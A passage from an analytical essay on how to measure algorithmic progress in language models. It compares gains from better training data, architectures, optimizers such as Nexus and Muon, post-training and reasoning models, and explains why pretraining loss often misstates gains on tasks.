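The separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 times multiply to 44, but Patel and Han measured a gain of about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57 times per year, when they compared the newest recipe and corpus together with the oldest pair. They nevertheless consider the two kinds of improvement mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus once at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and adding a fixed effect for each recipe to a fixed effect for each corpus explained 88% of the variation in scores. Recipes and corpora therefore mostly ranked the same way whatever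 they were paired with, but this does not justify multiplying the separate compute savings.

The experiment gives no loss-based multiplier for the corpora, because any single test text would have favoured the corpus it most resembled. Recipes can be compared by loss, since researchers can train them all on the same corpus. In one such comparison that Patel and Han mention, the recipe from GPT-NeoX, an open model, reached a lower loss on FineWeb-Edu text than the GPT-2 recipe but scored lower on OLMES at 10¹⁹ FLOP. They suspect noise in the benchmark, which is plausible because NeoX had scored higher at the smaller budgets.

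Scale could change the relative importance of data and training recipes in either direction. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText can supply that many tokens without repetition, so the experiment mostly tested the quality of the corpora, not their size. Training a much larger model would require repeating OpenWebText many times, which would make newer and larger corpora more valuable.

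Patel and Han emphasise considerations on the other side. Data quality matters a great deal for small models because they have little capacity, while large ones can absorb mediocre text along with the good. Strict filtering may also leave so little text that a large model has to train on the same documents dozens of times. Many recipe improvements, meanwhile, make bigger compute budgets usable by preventing large training runs from failing or running out of memory, but save almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

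The choice of benchmark matters as much as the scale. Training on the Pile gave much worse results than training on the older OpenWebText, probably because its patents, court opinions, biomedical papers and code do little to help a model answer easy multiple-choice questions in English. Patel and Han expect tests of coding or problem-solving to give very different multipliers.

### The case for data and the estimates from loss

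Millidge's claim that most algorithmic progress is data progress rests mainly on experience in the field. His best example compares two open model families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 2, which have almost the same architecture and training setup. Qwen3 performs far better, which Millidge attributes to training data that is larger and much closer to what benchmarks test, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of about $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI laboratories.

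The example does not isolate the effect of data quality, because a larger dataset also means more training compute. Millidge also expects that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 at things like recalling obscure forum posts from 2008. If so, Llama 2 could have a lower loss on old web pages even though nearly everyone considers it the worse model.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* largely accepts the argument. It attributes most of the improvement to data and some to innovations whose gains grow with compute. One reason for favouring data is that capabilities kept rising in a year when training compute grew little and scale-dependent gains should therefore have been small.

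Estimates based on loss seem to contradict this. Of the 22,000-fold gain estimated for 2012 to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 3,360 to innovations other than data, which leaves a factor of 6.5. If better data explained all of that, it would have contributed a factor of only 1.19 per year. But the 6.5 is very uncertain. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP and changed the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% either way, their total for innovations other than data ranged from 485 to 35,860. The low end would leave a factor of 45 for data and everything else, and the high end would leave nothing.

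Even an exact remainder would not measure how much data contributes to task performance. The 22,000 figure is based on perplexity on Wikipedia and newspaper text, and Gundlach and colleagues trained and tested all their models on C4. Adding a billion synthetic exam questions to a model's training data would do little to lower its loss on any of these texts. Gundlach and colleagues avoided experiments on data because perplexity depends on the dataset.

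A short derivation shows how the two claims fit together. Suppose a model trained on the old data must reach a general loss of L₀ to achieve some task score, while a model trained on the new data needs only L₁, which is higher. C_old(L) and C_new(L) are again the compute needed to reach a loss of L. The gain measured by the task score is

C_old(L₀) / C_new(L₁) = [C_old(L₁) / C_new(L₁)] × [C_old(L₀) / C_old(L₁)]

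The first bracket is the gain a loss study would report at L₁. The second is the factor by which the old method would have to increase its compute to lower its loss from L₁ to L₀, because it needs a lower loss than the new method to get the same score. When the architecture changes but the data doesn't, L₀ and L₁ are usually about equal, so the second bracket is close to 1.

With better data, the second bracket may account for most of the gain. Suppose the new data leave the loss at any given budget unchanged, so that the first bracket is 1. If the old method has to lower its reducible loss from 1.2 to 1.0 to match the task score reached with the new data, and that loss falls as C^(−0.10), the second bracket is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. A study that measured only loss would miss this sixfold gain. In the comparison of FineWeb-Edu and C4 above, both models used about the same compute and reached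 the same average general loss, so all of FineWeb-Edu's advantage on the tasks belongs in the second bracket.

Millidge's argument is about the whole product, and Gundlach and colleagues' accounting covers only the first bracket, so both could be right. Besides the choice of metric, they probably also differ because they cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues' accounting stops in 2023. According to their reading of *DataComp-LM*, most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, and DCLM-Baseline, which appeared in 2024, brought a roughly tenfold gain. That comparison uses task scores, so even by that measure, much of the progress in public web data seems to have come after the period the loss estimates cover.

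### Preparation for the test

One objection is that selecting data for benchmark performance only prepares models for the benchmarks. The best evidence for this comes from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that newer base models lost nearly all their lead over older ones at equal compute once every model had the same fine-tuning.

They also reproduced the lead artificially. They took models trained before November 2023, fine-tuned copies of the larger ones on test-like questions, and compared the copies with the originals. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had outscored the older ones. When they then fine-tuned both groups on the same questions, that lead disappeared too.

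Their comparison of model families is relevant to Millidge's example. Before the correction, Qwen 1.5, whose developers had included instruction data in pretraining, beat Llama 2 at every level of compute. Pythia, an older family trained on The Pile, did no better than chance. After the same fine-tuning, all three families followed nearly the same trend. Qwen3 came later and was not in the study, so its advantage over Llama 2 may be more substantial, but raw benchmark scores cannot establish that.

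Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the same effect explains much of what people call data quality. They point out that DCLM-Baseline's filter favours text resembling a popular post-training dataset. Removing leaked questions, as Li and colleagues did, does not answer this objection, because a model can learn to handle a type of question without seeing the test. Li and colleagues did check whether models trained on their filtered data still benefited from later instruction tuning, and found that they did.

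The correction may also remove real gains. Fine-tuning for GSM8K used enough mathematics problems for models to learn some mathematics as well as the question format. If a newer model had already learned that mathematics from better pretraining data, the correction would hide the benefit. The correction cannot be used for the many tasks that lack a large supply of suitable training questions.

Patel and Han scored their models straight after pretraining, so their 12-fold gain may reflect both text that models learn more from and text that merely resembles the test. Fine-tuning all 49 combinations on the same questions before scoring them would help separate these two effects.

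## Architectures and training methods that change loss and task scores differently

Two models trained on the same data to the same loss usually have similar abilities, but not always. An architecture or optimizer can improve some kinds of prediction more than others, and it can make a model easier or harder to fine-tune. Average loss may not reflect either effect.

### What the average hides

Pretraining loss gives every token the same weight, and many tokens are easy to predict, such as common words, punctuation and the second halves of long words. A task may depend on a few tokens that are rare in ordinary text, such as a name from several pages earlier or the one difficult step in a proof.

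Suppose 0.5% of tokens are names that a model can predict only by finding them earlier in the text. Model A has a loss of 2.0 on these tokens and model B has a loss of 0.5, so A gives the right name a probability of 14% and B gives it 61%. This difference changes the average loss over all tokens by only 0.0075. If A's average loss on the other tokens is lower by about that much, the two models have the same overall loss, but B is far better at any task that consists of copying names.

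Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, tested how evenly a change in architecture or training method affects loss across different batches of text. They trained GPT-style models with 124 million to 4.5 billion parameters on FineWeb, a web corpus, using six optimizers. Two 124-million-parameter models, one trained with Adam, long the default optimizer, and the other with the newer Muon, differed in loss by about 0.07 on nearly every one of 20,480 batches of held-out text. The gap between models also stayed nearly constant across batches when they changed how the model encodes word order, restricted attention to nearby tokens, swapped the activation function or halved the width. The gap varied across batches when one model was a twelfth as wide as the other, or when one had trained on research papers or code instead of web text.

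This is good evidence that such choices rarely shift a model's strengths from one kind of text to another, but weaker evidence about rare tokens within a text. If names made up about 0.5% of every batch, the gap between models A and B would also look constant. The gap can't be exactly constant across single tokens, because loss cannot fall below zero, so no model can be 0.07 better on a token to which the other model already gives a probability above 93%. The improvement has to come from harder tokens, and batch averages do not show which ones.

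### Transformers and Mamba

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found a close match between Transformers and Mamba, which is the strongest evidence that architecture makes little difference at equal loss. Mamba's 0.16 lead in task loss after training on FineWeb-Edu is probably real, because a slightly smaller pair of models, with about 365 million parameters each, showed a similar 0.18 gap. More than half of the 0.16 comes from ARC-Easy, and the two architectures differ by only 0.01 on HellaSwag.

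However, these benchmarks don't test copying from a long document, where the two designs differ most in principle because Mamba keeps a fixed-size running summary of the text. A list of 1,000 random eight-digit phone numbers contains about 26,600 bits of information, and longer lists contain more, so any fixed-size summary will eventually be too small to hold the whole list. Ordinary text seldom requires exact recall on that scale, so the limitation might raise Mamba's average loss very little, and short multiple-choice questions would not reveal it either.

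### Facts and reasoning

Mixture-of-experts models are a clearer exception. They use only a few of their "experts" for each token, so they can have far more parameters than ordinary, "dense" models with the same compute per token.

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, trained dense and mixture-of-experts models on about 65 billion tokens. All the models had 20 layers. The dense models were 256 to 4,096 units wide, and most of the mixture-of-experts models were 256 to 1,024 units wide with 8 to 64 experts, two of which processed each token. They trained one set of models on web text and Wikipedia, and another on mathematics. At the same validation perplexity, the mixture-of-experts models scored higher than the dense models on factual questions from tests such as TriviaQA, and about the same on commonsense and mathematics benchmarks.

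So in this experiment, an efficiency gain measured by loss would carry over to reasoning but understate the gain on factual questions. The paper is better known for a different comparison, in which mixture-of-experts models did worse on reasoning than dense models with the same total number of parameters. That comparison is more relevant to memory use than to training efficiency, because training compute depends on the parameters active on each token.

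Two artificial tasks suggest why adding experts helps models more with facts than with reasoning. In one, models memorised a phone book of random names and numbers. How much they could memorise depended on their total parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many. In the other, models had to find the shortest path through a network of 50 points. Adding experts helped little, and accuracy rose with the number of active parameters.

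Jelassi and colleagues also derived the difference mathematically. To memorise n random sequences, a dense model needs about n parameters, while a mixture-of-experts model can do it with about √(nm) active parameters, where m is the model's width. For 100 million sequences and a width of 1,000, that is 100 million parameters for the dense model and roughly 320,000 active parameters for the mixture-of-experts model, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For path-finding, however, they proved that a one-layer model below a certain width cannot solve even a simple version of the problem, however many experts it has.

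Looped models, by contrast, add compute without adding parameters, by passing each token through the same layers several times. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that looped models do about as well as ordinary Transformers on reasoning but much worse on memorisation. This fits the idea that factual recall depends on total parameters and reasoning depends more on compute per token. However, the models were not compared at equal loss, so the finding does not show how far a gain measured by loss would misstate the gain on tasks.

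The effect of looping on benchmark scores also depends on model size. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compared looped models with standard ones that had a separate set of layers for each pass. The standard models did better on benchmarks, by a margin that grew with the number of passes and shrank as the models got larger. An experiment on small models could therefore make looping look worse than it would be in a large model.

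### Depth and width

Even the shape of an ordinary Transformer can affect how loss relates to task scores. According to *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, a 2021 study of Google's T5 models found that deep, narrow models did better on downstream tasks than models with other shapes, despite similar pretraining losses.

*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares two models of about the same size, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. One had 64 layers and a width of 2,048, and the other had 256 layers and a width of 1,024. Their sizes are similar because the parameters in a layer grow with the square of its width. The wide model reached a clearly lower training loss but scored slightly worse on downstream tasks. Switching from the deep shape to the wide one therefore counts as an efficiency gain when measured by loss, but as a slight decline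 when measured by these tasks.

Results from comparing architectures at one model size may not hold at another. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures, including mixture-of-experts and looped designs, and found that the best one changed with scale.

### One optimizer, two gains

Comparing optimizers gives a cleaner test, because researchers can keep the data, architecture and compute the same. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed to improve task performance at a given loss.

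Ordinary training lowers the average loss over many sources, such as web pages, mathematics and code, and an update that helps with one source may do little for another. Nexus favours updates that help with several at once:

1. It makes a temporary copy of the model.
2. It takes a small step on one batch, then another on the next batch from wherever the first step ended, and so on.
3. It hands the total movement to an ordinary optimizer, which treats it as a single gradient and updates the real model.

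Because each step starts where the last one ended, the total movement favours directions on which the batches agree. The procedure adds almost no compute.

The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from the same private dataset. They tested AdamW (a common version of Adam), AdamW with Nexus, and Muon, and averaged the results over eight benchmarks:

| Optimizer | Pretraining loss | Loss on task answers | Accuracy |
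|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.606 | 1.633 | 37.1% |
| AdamW with Nexus | 1.602 | 1.601 | 40.3% |
| Muon | 1.577 | 1.606 | 39.4% |

Nexus barely changed the pretraining loss but raised accuracy by more than Muon did.

These differences can be converted into compute by comparing them with how AdamW improves as its budget grows. A smaller AdamW model had a loss of 1.826 and an accuracy of 21.9%. It had 520 million parameters, against 2.3 billion for the large one when both counts leave out the parameters that represent individual tokens, and it trained on 50 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, the large model took 9.7 times as much compute. That increase lowered the loss by 0.220 and raised accuracy by 15.2 points. If both change in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the gains from Nexus are

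by loss: 9.7^(0.004/0.220) = 1.04

by accuracy: 9.7^(3.2/15.2) = 1.6

A second yardstick is available, because the researchers also trained the large AdamW model on twice as many tokens. Its loss fell by 0.015 and its accuracy rose by 0.9 points. The two yardsticks give these compute-equivalent gains over AdamW:

| Optimizer | Yardstick | Gain by loss | Gain by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus | Larger model and more tokens | 1.04× | 1.6× |
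| Muon | Larger model and more tokens | 1.35× | 1.4× |
| Nexus | Twice the tokens only | 1.2× | 12× |
| Muon | Twice the tokens only | 3.8× | 5.9× |

The first yardstick is more trustworthy. Training the same model for longer brings diminishing returns, and a 0.9-point rise could be mostly noise, so the 12-fold figure should not be taken literally. By the first yardstick, Muon's two gains are nearly equal. This agrees with another result from Chen and colleagues, who plotted task loss against pretraining loss during training and found that the curves for Adam and Muon almost overlapped. For Nexus, almost none of the gain shows up in pretraining loss.

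The size of that gain is uncertain. More than half of the rise in average accuracy comes from one benchmark, GSM8K, which rose from 44% to 59%, while the science test GPQA fell by 3.2 points. In another pair of 3-billion-parameter models, tested partway through training, AdamW led by 41.4% to 39.9%, but Nexus led by 42.7% to 40.7% after both had the same fine-tuning. The loss on task answers is steadier evidence, since Nexus had the lower average in both of these tests. By the first yardstick, that loss also gives a gain of 1.6.

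Nexus appears to help most on subjects that are scarce in the training data, which contribute least to the average loss. When mathematics made up 10% of the data, Nexus scored 15 points higher than AdamW on GSM8K and about one point higher on MMLU. When mathematics made up 70%, Nexus scored one point lower on GSM8K but 5.8 points higher on MMLU.

Nexus does not necessarily contradict the finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that optimizer settings have almost no effect on the relation between losses. They varied the learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay, but only with AdamW, because most of their runs with plain Adam failed to converge. They also said that a new kind of optimization might behave differently. Nexus is only one example so far, and it has done worse on tasks with Muon than with AdamW. Its 1.6-fold gain is also much smaller than the 12-fold gain that Patel and Han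 measured from better corpora.

Loss may sometimes appear not to predict accuracy only because the models being compared have similar losses. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compared two Mamba models with 130 million parameters, one trained with Muon and the other with AdamW. Their losses differed by 0.017, but their average accuracy over seven tasks was 41.7% for Muon and 42.0% for AdamW. Between the two smallest AdamW models in the Nexus study, a drop in loss of that size corresponds to about 0.7 points of accuracy. Models this small score close to chance on several of the seven tasks, so noise could easily hide such a difference.

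### Equal predictions, different representations

Developers often fine-tune a model before using it, and the result depends on the model's internal representations as well as its predictions. Two models could make identical predictions, and so have the same loss on any text, but differ in how easily they learn a new task.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, showed this with artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. One dataset came from a randomly generated grammar. Transformers learned to fill in missing tokens, and the researchers then trained a simple classifier to read hidden grammatical categories from each model's internal representations. They compared a normal model with 235 million parameters, a second one trained with an extra objective meant to spoil its performance on later tasks, and an imaginary lookup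 table that represents each sentence only by the correct probabilities for the missing tokens:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Spoiled training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table had the best possible loss but the worst scores, because the classifier had much more trouble recovering the grammar from the table's perfect predictions than from a trained network's representations. Larger models also scored 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 points higher than smaller ones on the three artificial datasets, at almost the same loss.

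Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. They measured it by adding up the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter, so a lower total means a flatter model. On a third task, the total was 8.0 for the normal model and 19.3 for the spoiled one, and their accuracies were 55.7% and 50.2%. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the randomness of training on small batches moves a model towards flatter solutions once it has reached the lowest possible loss.

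The experiment shows that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability. It is much weaker evidence about how often ordinary training methods produce such a gap, because one model was deliberately impaired and the effect was strongest near the lowest possible loss, which, according to the paper, is currently out of reach for real, large-scale text.

### Lower loss and worse fine-tuning

Similar problems occur with real language models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at each training step. Lower pretraining loss usually went with better downstream performance, but in three of the five groups of models, some with lower loss did worse. Choosing the weight decay by loss alone would therefore not always produce the best model.

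Longer pretraining can have the same effect. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion on several standard benchmarks. The longer run used 30% more compute, so an ordinary scaling law would predict a lower loss.

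Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive to change, so fine-tuning disrupts more of what the model has learned. This seems to conflict with the results from Liu and colleagues, whose models became less sensitive to such changes and did better on downstream tasks when training continued after the loss had stopped falling. Those models had already learned simple artificial text almost perfectly, while Springer and colleagues' OLMo-1B was still far from that point on real text. The effect of extra training therefore seems to depend on the data and the stage of training, not just the number of steps.

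The harm also appeared after unusually long training. At 2.3 trillion tokens, OLMo-1B had been trained on about 2,300 tokens per parameter, more than 100 times the compute-optimal ratio of roughly 20. Loss-based estimates are most likely to overstate how much additional pretraining helps after fine-tuning when models have been trained this long.

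## Post-training and reasoning gains outside the reach of loss

Researchers measure pretraining loss before post-training, so it doesn't reflect gains from later teaching the model to follow instructions, use a calculator or reason at length before answering. These steps can raise task scores substantially. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 22 points apart. Measuring the loss again after post-training doesn't solve the problem, because post-training usually makes the loss on ordinary text worse.

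### Higher scores, higher loss

Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, measured perplexity per word on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and research papers:

| Model family | Base model, 7 billion parameters | Same model after post-training | Base model, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 9.9 | 13.9 | 8.8 |
| OLMo 2 | 9.8 | 12.8 | 8.8 |

Converted to loss, the harm from post-training was two to three times the benefit of nearly doubling the model's size. Judged by loss alone, developers would be better off skipping post-training.

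Post-training can make a model worse at predicting even text that resembles its post-training data. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. The RLHF versions had higher perplexity on all nine collections of text, including conversations with chat assistants, and further training on each collection did not close the gap. The researchers attribute this to RLHF concentrating probability on fewer continuations, which makes the model's own text more predictable and a long, coherent answer easier to write. When continuing their own text, RLHF models gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models.

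Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers has a similar effect, because the reward depends on how often the model is right. If the probability of a correct answer falls from 1% to 0.01%, the expected reward hardly changes, but the loss on that answer doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained directly for success rate had very poor perplexity. Models rewarded for the log-probability of the correct answer did well on both measures, so the conflict between success rate and perplexity depends partly on the choice of reward.

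Tool use can raise scores with little change in loss. *Toolformer* (2023) describes a version of the open model GPT-J fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Fine-tuning raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.9 to 10.3, measured with tool calls disabled. A copy fine-tuned on the same text without tool calls also scored 10.3, so the new text caused the rise. With its tools, the model beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train.

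An addition that helps a model predict text can lower its measured loss if researchers switch the addition on during measurement. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a model that looks up similar passages in a database while predicting. On one set of Wikipedia articles, the lookup lowered perplexity by more than a 43-fold increase in training compute would have. On another text collection, it made almost no difference.

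### Reading a gain off the scaling curve

Researchers measure a post-training method's compute-equivalent gain against extra pretraining. If the score climbs in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and multiplying compute by R adds s points, a method that adds Δ points has a gain of

R^(Δ/s)

In one case, Davidson and colleagues consider a verifier, a model that grades candidate solutions to mathematics problems so the system can submit the best one. OpenAI researchers found that a verifier trained on human judgments of each reasoning step scored about 8 points higher than one trained only on whether the final answer was right. Pretraining a model with about 200 times more compute raised the score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. The gain from the better verifier is therefore equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

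The estimate depends heavily on how much the extra pretraining helped. Here is what the same 8 points would be worth if the 200-fold increase had added more or fewer points:

| Points added by 200 times more pretraining | Gain assigned to an 8-point rise |
|---|---|
| 40 | 2.9× |
| 20 | 8.3× |
| 10 | 69× |
| 5 | 4,800× |
| 2 | 1.6 billion× |

A very large gain may therefore mean only that the test responds weakly to pretraining. For example, Minerva is a version of Google's PaLM model that was trained further on carefully cleaned scientific papers. A straight-line fit put the gain from this extra training at 5 on GSM8K but 1,700 on the harder MATH benchmark. When the model also answered each MATH question many times and submitted its most common answer, the gain rose to 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates "implausibly high". A direct comparison is more reliable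 because it doesn't need a fitted curve. Minerva with 8 billion parameters outscored PaLM with 540 billion on MATH, which shows that the gain was more than 67 but not how much more.

A flat curve can also result from badly trained comparison models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before answering, had a gain of about 9 on several benchmarks when Davidson and colleagues used results from PaLM. But the largest PaLM model was trained on too little data for its size, so scaling up helped less than it should have. With results from newer Anthropic models and less mathematical tests, the gain fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. The eighth was a set of algebra questions. Without chain-of-thought, the larger model did worse on it than the smaller one, so the curve sloped downwards. The formula then gave a meaningless gain of 0.05, even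 though chain-of-thought raised the larger model's accuracy by more than ten points.

### Individual methods in 2023

Davidson and colleagues' survey, from December 2023, was the first to put many post-training methods on this scale. Epoch AI later summarised its estimates as usually 5 to 30 times for a single method. They come from published results, not new experiments, and many are lower bounds:

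| Method | Gain | One-off cost, as a share of pretraining | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20× on some tests, none on translation | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9× on many tests | none | 10× |
| Choosing among 100 solutions with a verifier | over 26× | 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10× | 2.5% | unchanged |
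| Instruction tuning and RLHF (InstructGPT) | none to over 3,900× | 0.3% | unchanged |

The figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is based on how often people preferred its responses, which is what RLHF had trained it for. InstructGPT showed no gain on many standard language benchmarks. Researchers may also have chosen tests that suited their methods. The survey is good evidence that a small amount of post-training can replace a large amount of pretraining on particular tasks, but weak evidence about how much post-training improves a model overall.

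These are one-time gains, so they do not give a yearly rate. Like gains from changes in architecture, they probably overlap, so they can't simply be multiplied. Epoch AI's Anson Ho concluded in February 2026 that there was too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend. The only yearly figure he found was Anthropic's informal estimate of 3 times per year, for which Anthropic gave no reasoning. Ho's own guess for all software progress, counting both pretraining and post-training compute, was about 10 times per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

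Some people doubt that such gains belong on this scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* classes RLHF and reinforcement learning on checkable problems as important changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". This is right for tasks that a base model could not do with any amount of pretraining, such as operating a web browser it has no access to. It is less convincing for exams on which scores were already rising steadily with pretraining compute, because that trend can be used to convert a score gain into an equivalent increase in compute.

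### Early reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first of the reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against pretraining compute and used it to find the compute that corresponded to o1's score. On the hardest set of GPQA science questions, this was about 9 times GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

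They repeated this for other OpenAI models and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, using GPQA, the hardest MATH questions and a mock AIME mathematics competition. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Ho and Berg think this is plausibly a bigger gain than the Transformer brought, at least on these benchmarks. That comparison depends on the estimate for the Transformer, which ranges from 7 to 352 in loss-based studies.

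Ho and Berg's pairs of models are partly guesswork. They had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, and o3 may have come from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Their curve could also understate the gain. It attributes all of the improvement in later GPT models to compute, but those models also had better pretraining methods, so the curve is too steep.

The gain varied considerably between tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, it was four times as large on the mock AIME as on GPQA. Of the benchmarks on which Epoch AI had tested suitable pairs, about 10% showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five points. Reasoning barely helped with creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken. Mathematics is easier to train for because software can check the answers, but this does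 not explain every case, since reasoning models also did better on AidanBench, which tests open-ended creative answers.

### What counts as compute

The tenfold estimate compares only pretraining budgets. It leaves out the compute for reasoning training and the extra compute that reasoning models use on every answer.

The extra training compute is easy to correct for. If post-training takes a fraction s of the pretraining compute, the old method could have spent the same amount on more pretraining, so the gain G becomes G/(1 + s). Ho and Berg thought that reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the compute of the models they studied, which would lower o1's gain from 9 to at least 7.5.

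The correction has become more important as post-training has grown. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, but that OpenAI's reinforcement-learning compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* pointed out that if reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would soon match the largest total training budgets. After that, it could grow only as fast as those budgets, about fourfold a year. Once post-training uses as much compute as pretraining, omitting post-training compute doubles the apparent gain.

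Inference compute matters more for the early reasoning models. With extended thinking switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as many output tokens as with it off. Ho and Berg compared the two modes and found that training and longer thinking contributed roughly equally to the gain. For a tenfold gain, an equal split means a factor of about 3.2 from each. This is how the gain would shrink as more compute is counted:

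| Basis of comparison | Gain |
|---|---|
| Pretraining compute only, extended thinking on | 10× |
| Pretraining compute only, extended thinking off | 3.2× |
| Extended thinking off, reasoning training adds 20% | 2.6× |
| Extended thinking off, reasoning training doubles the total | 1.6× |

Inference isn't fully constant even in the lower figures, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking still generated two to three times as much text as its predecessor.

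Holding inference fixed at a low level can also be unfair to the new method. Reasoning training teaches a model to make good use of a long answer, and an older model given the same number of tokens might waste most of them. Comparing the models at several levels of inference compute would be more informative. *Beyond Compression* (2026), a study of post-training for mathematics, suggests that the result would depend on the difficulty of the problems. Post-training mainly reduced the number of attempts needed to find a correct answer on easy problems, but on hard ones it could also produce solutions that the base model had not found.

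How much compute a method saves depends on how much people will use the model. The verifier that chooses among 100 solutions let a 6-billion-parameter model beat one that took 26 times as much compute to train. But it also multiplied the small model's compute per answer by 200, while the larger model uses about 26 times as much per answer as the small model alone. Suppose that, without the verifier, the small model would use 1% as much compute for answering questions over its lifetime as for training. With the verifier, training and inference together would take 3 times the small model's training compute, compared with 26.3 times for the larger model, so the saving would be about ninefold. If answering questions would instead take as much compute as training did, the totals would be 201 and 52 times the small model's training compute, and using the verifier would take nearly four times as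 much compute as using the larger model.

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that longer thinking has been more productive than reinforcement-learning training. From OpenAI's published benchmark charts, he estimates that matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. If so, most further gains from reasoning models will raise the cost of every answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making long answers useful, but gives the 10,000-fold figure little weight, because the main chart behind it has few data points and no numbers on its compute axis, and because training methods have probably improved since o3.

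The inference needed for a given score is also falling quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Tokens from the newer model cost more, so the price of reaching that score fell only about threefold. An estimate of training efficiency that ignores inference would miss this improvement.

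### Scaling reinforcement learning

Researchers can also measure efficiency within post-training, by asking how much reinforcement-learning compute one method needs to match another. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. They described the share of held-out problems it solved with an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

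R₀ is the starting score, C is the reinforcement-learning compute, A is the score the method would eventually reach, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the improvement, and B sets the curve's steepness. In the largest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted its results up to 100,000.

If two methods differ only in C_mid, the ratio of their C_mid values is the gain at every score. But Khatri and colleagues found that methods also differed in their ceilings. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling A from 0.52 to 0.61. A model without that fix would never reach a score of 0.55, so the compute-equivalent gain at that target is infinite. Some methods that looked better on small budgets also fell behind on large ones. And because compute was measured in GPU-hours, a method that only reduced idle chip time counted as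 more efficient, even if it saved no arithmetic operations.

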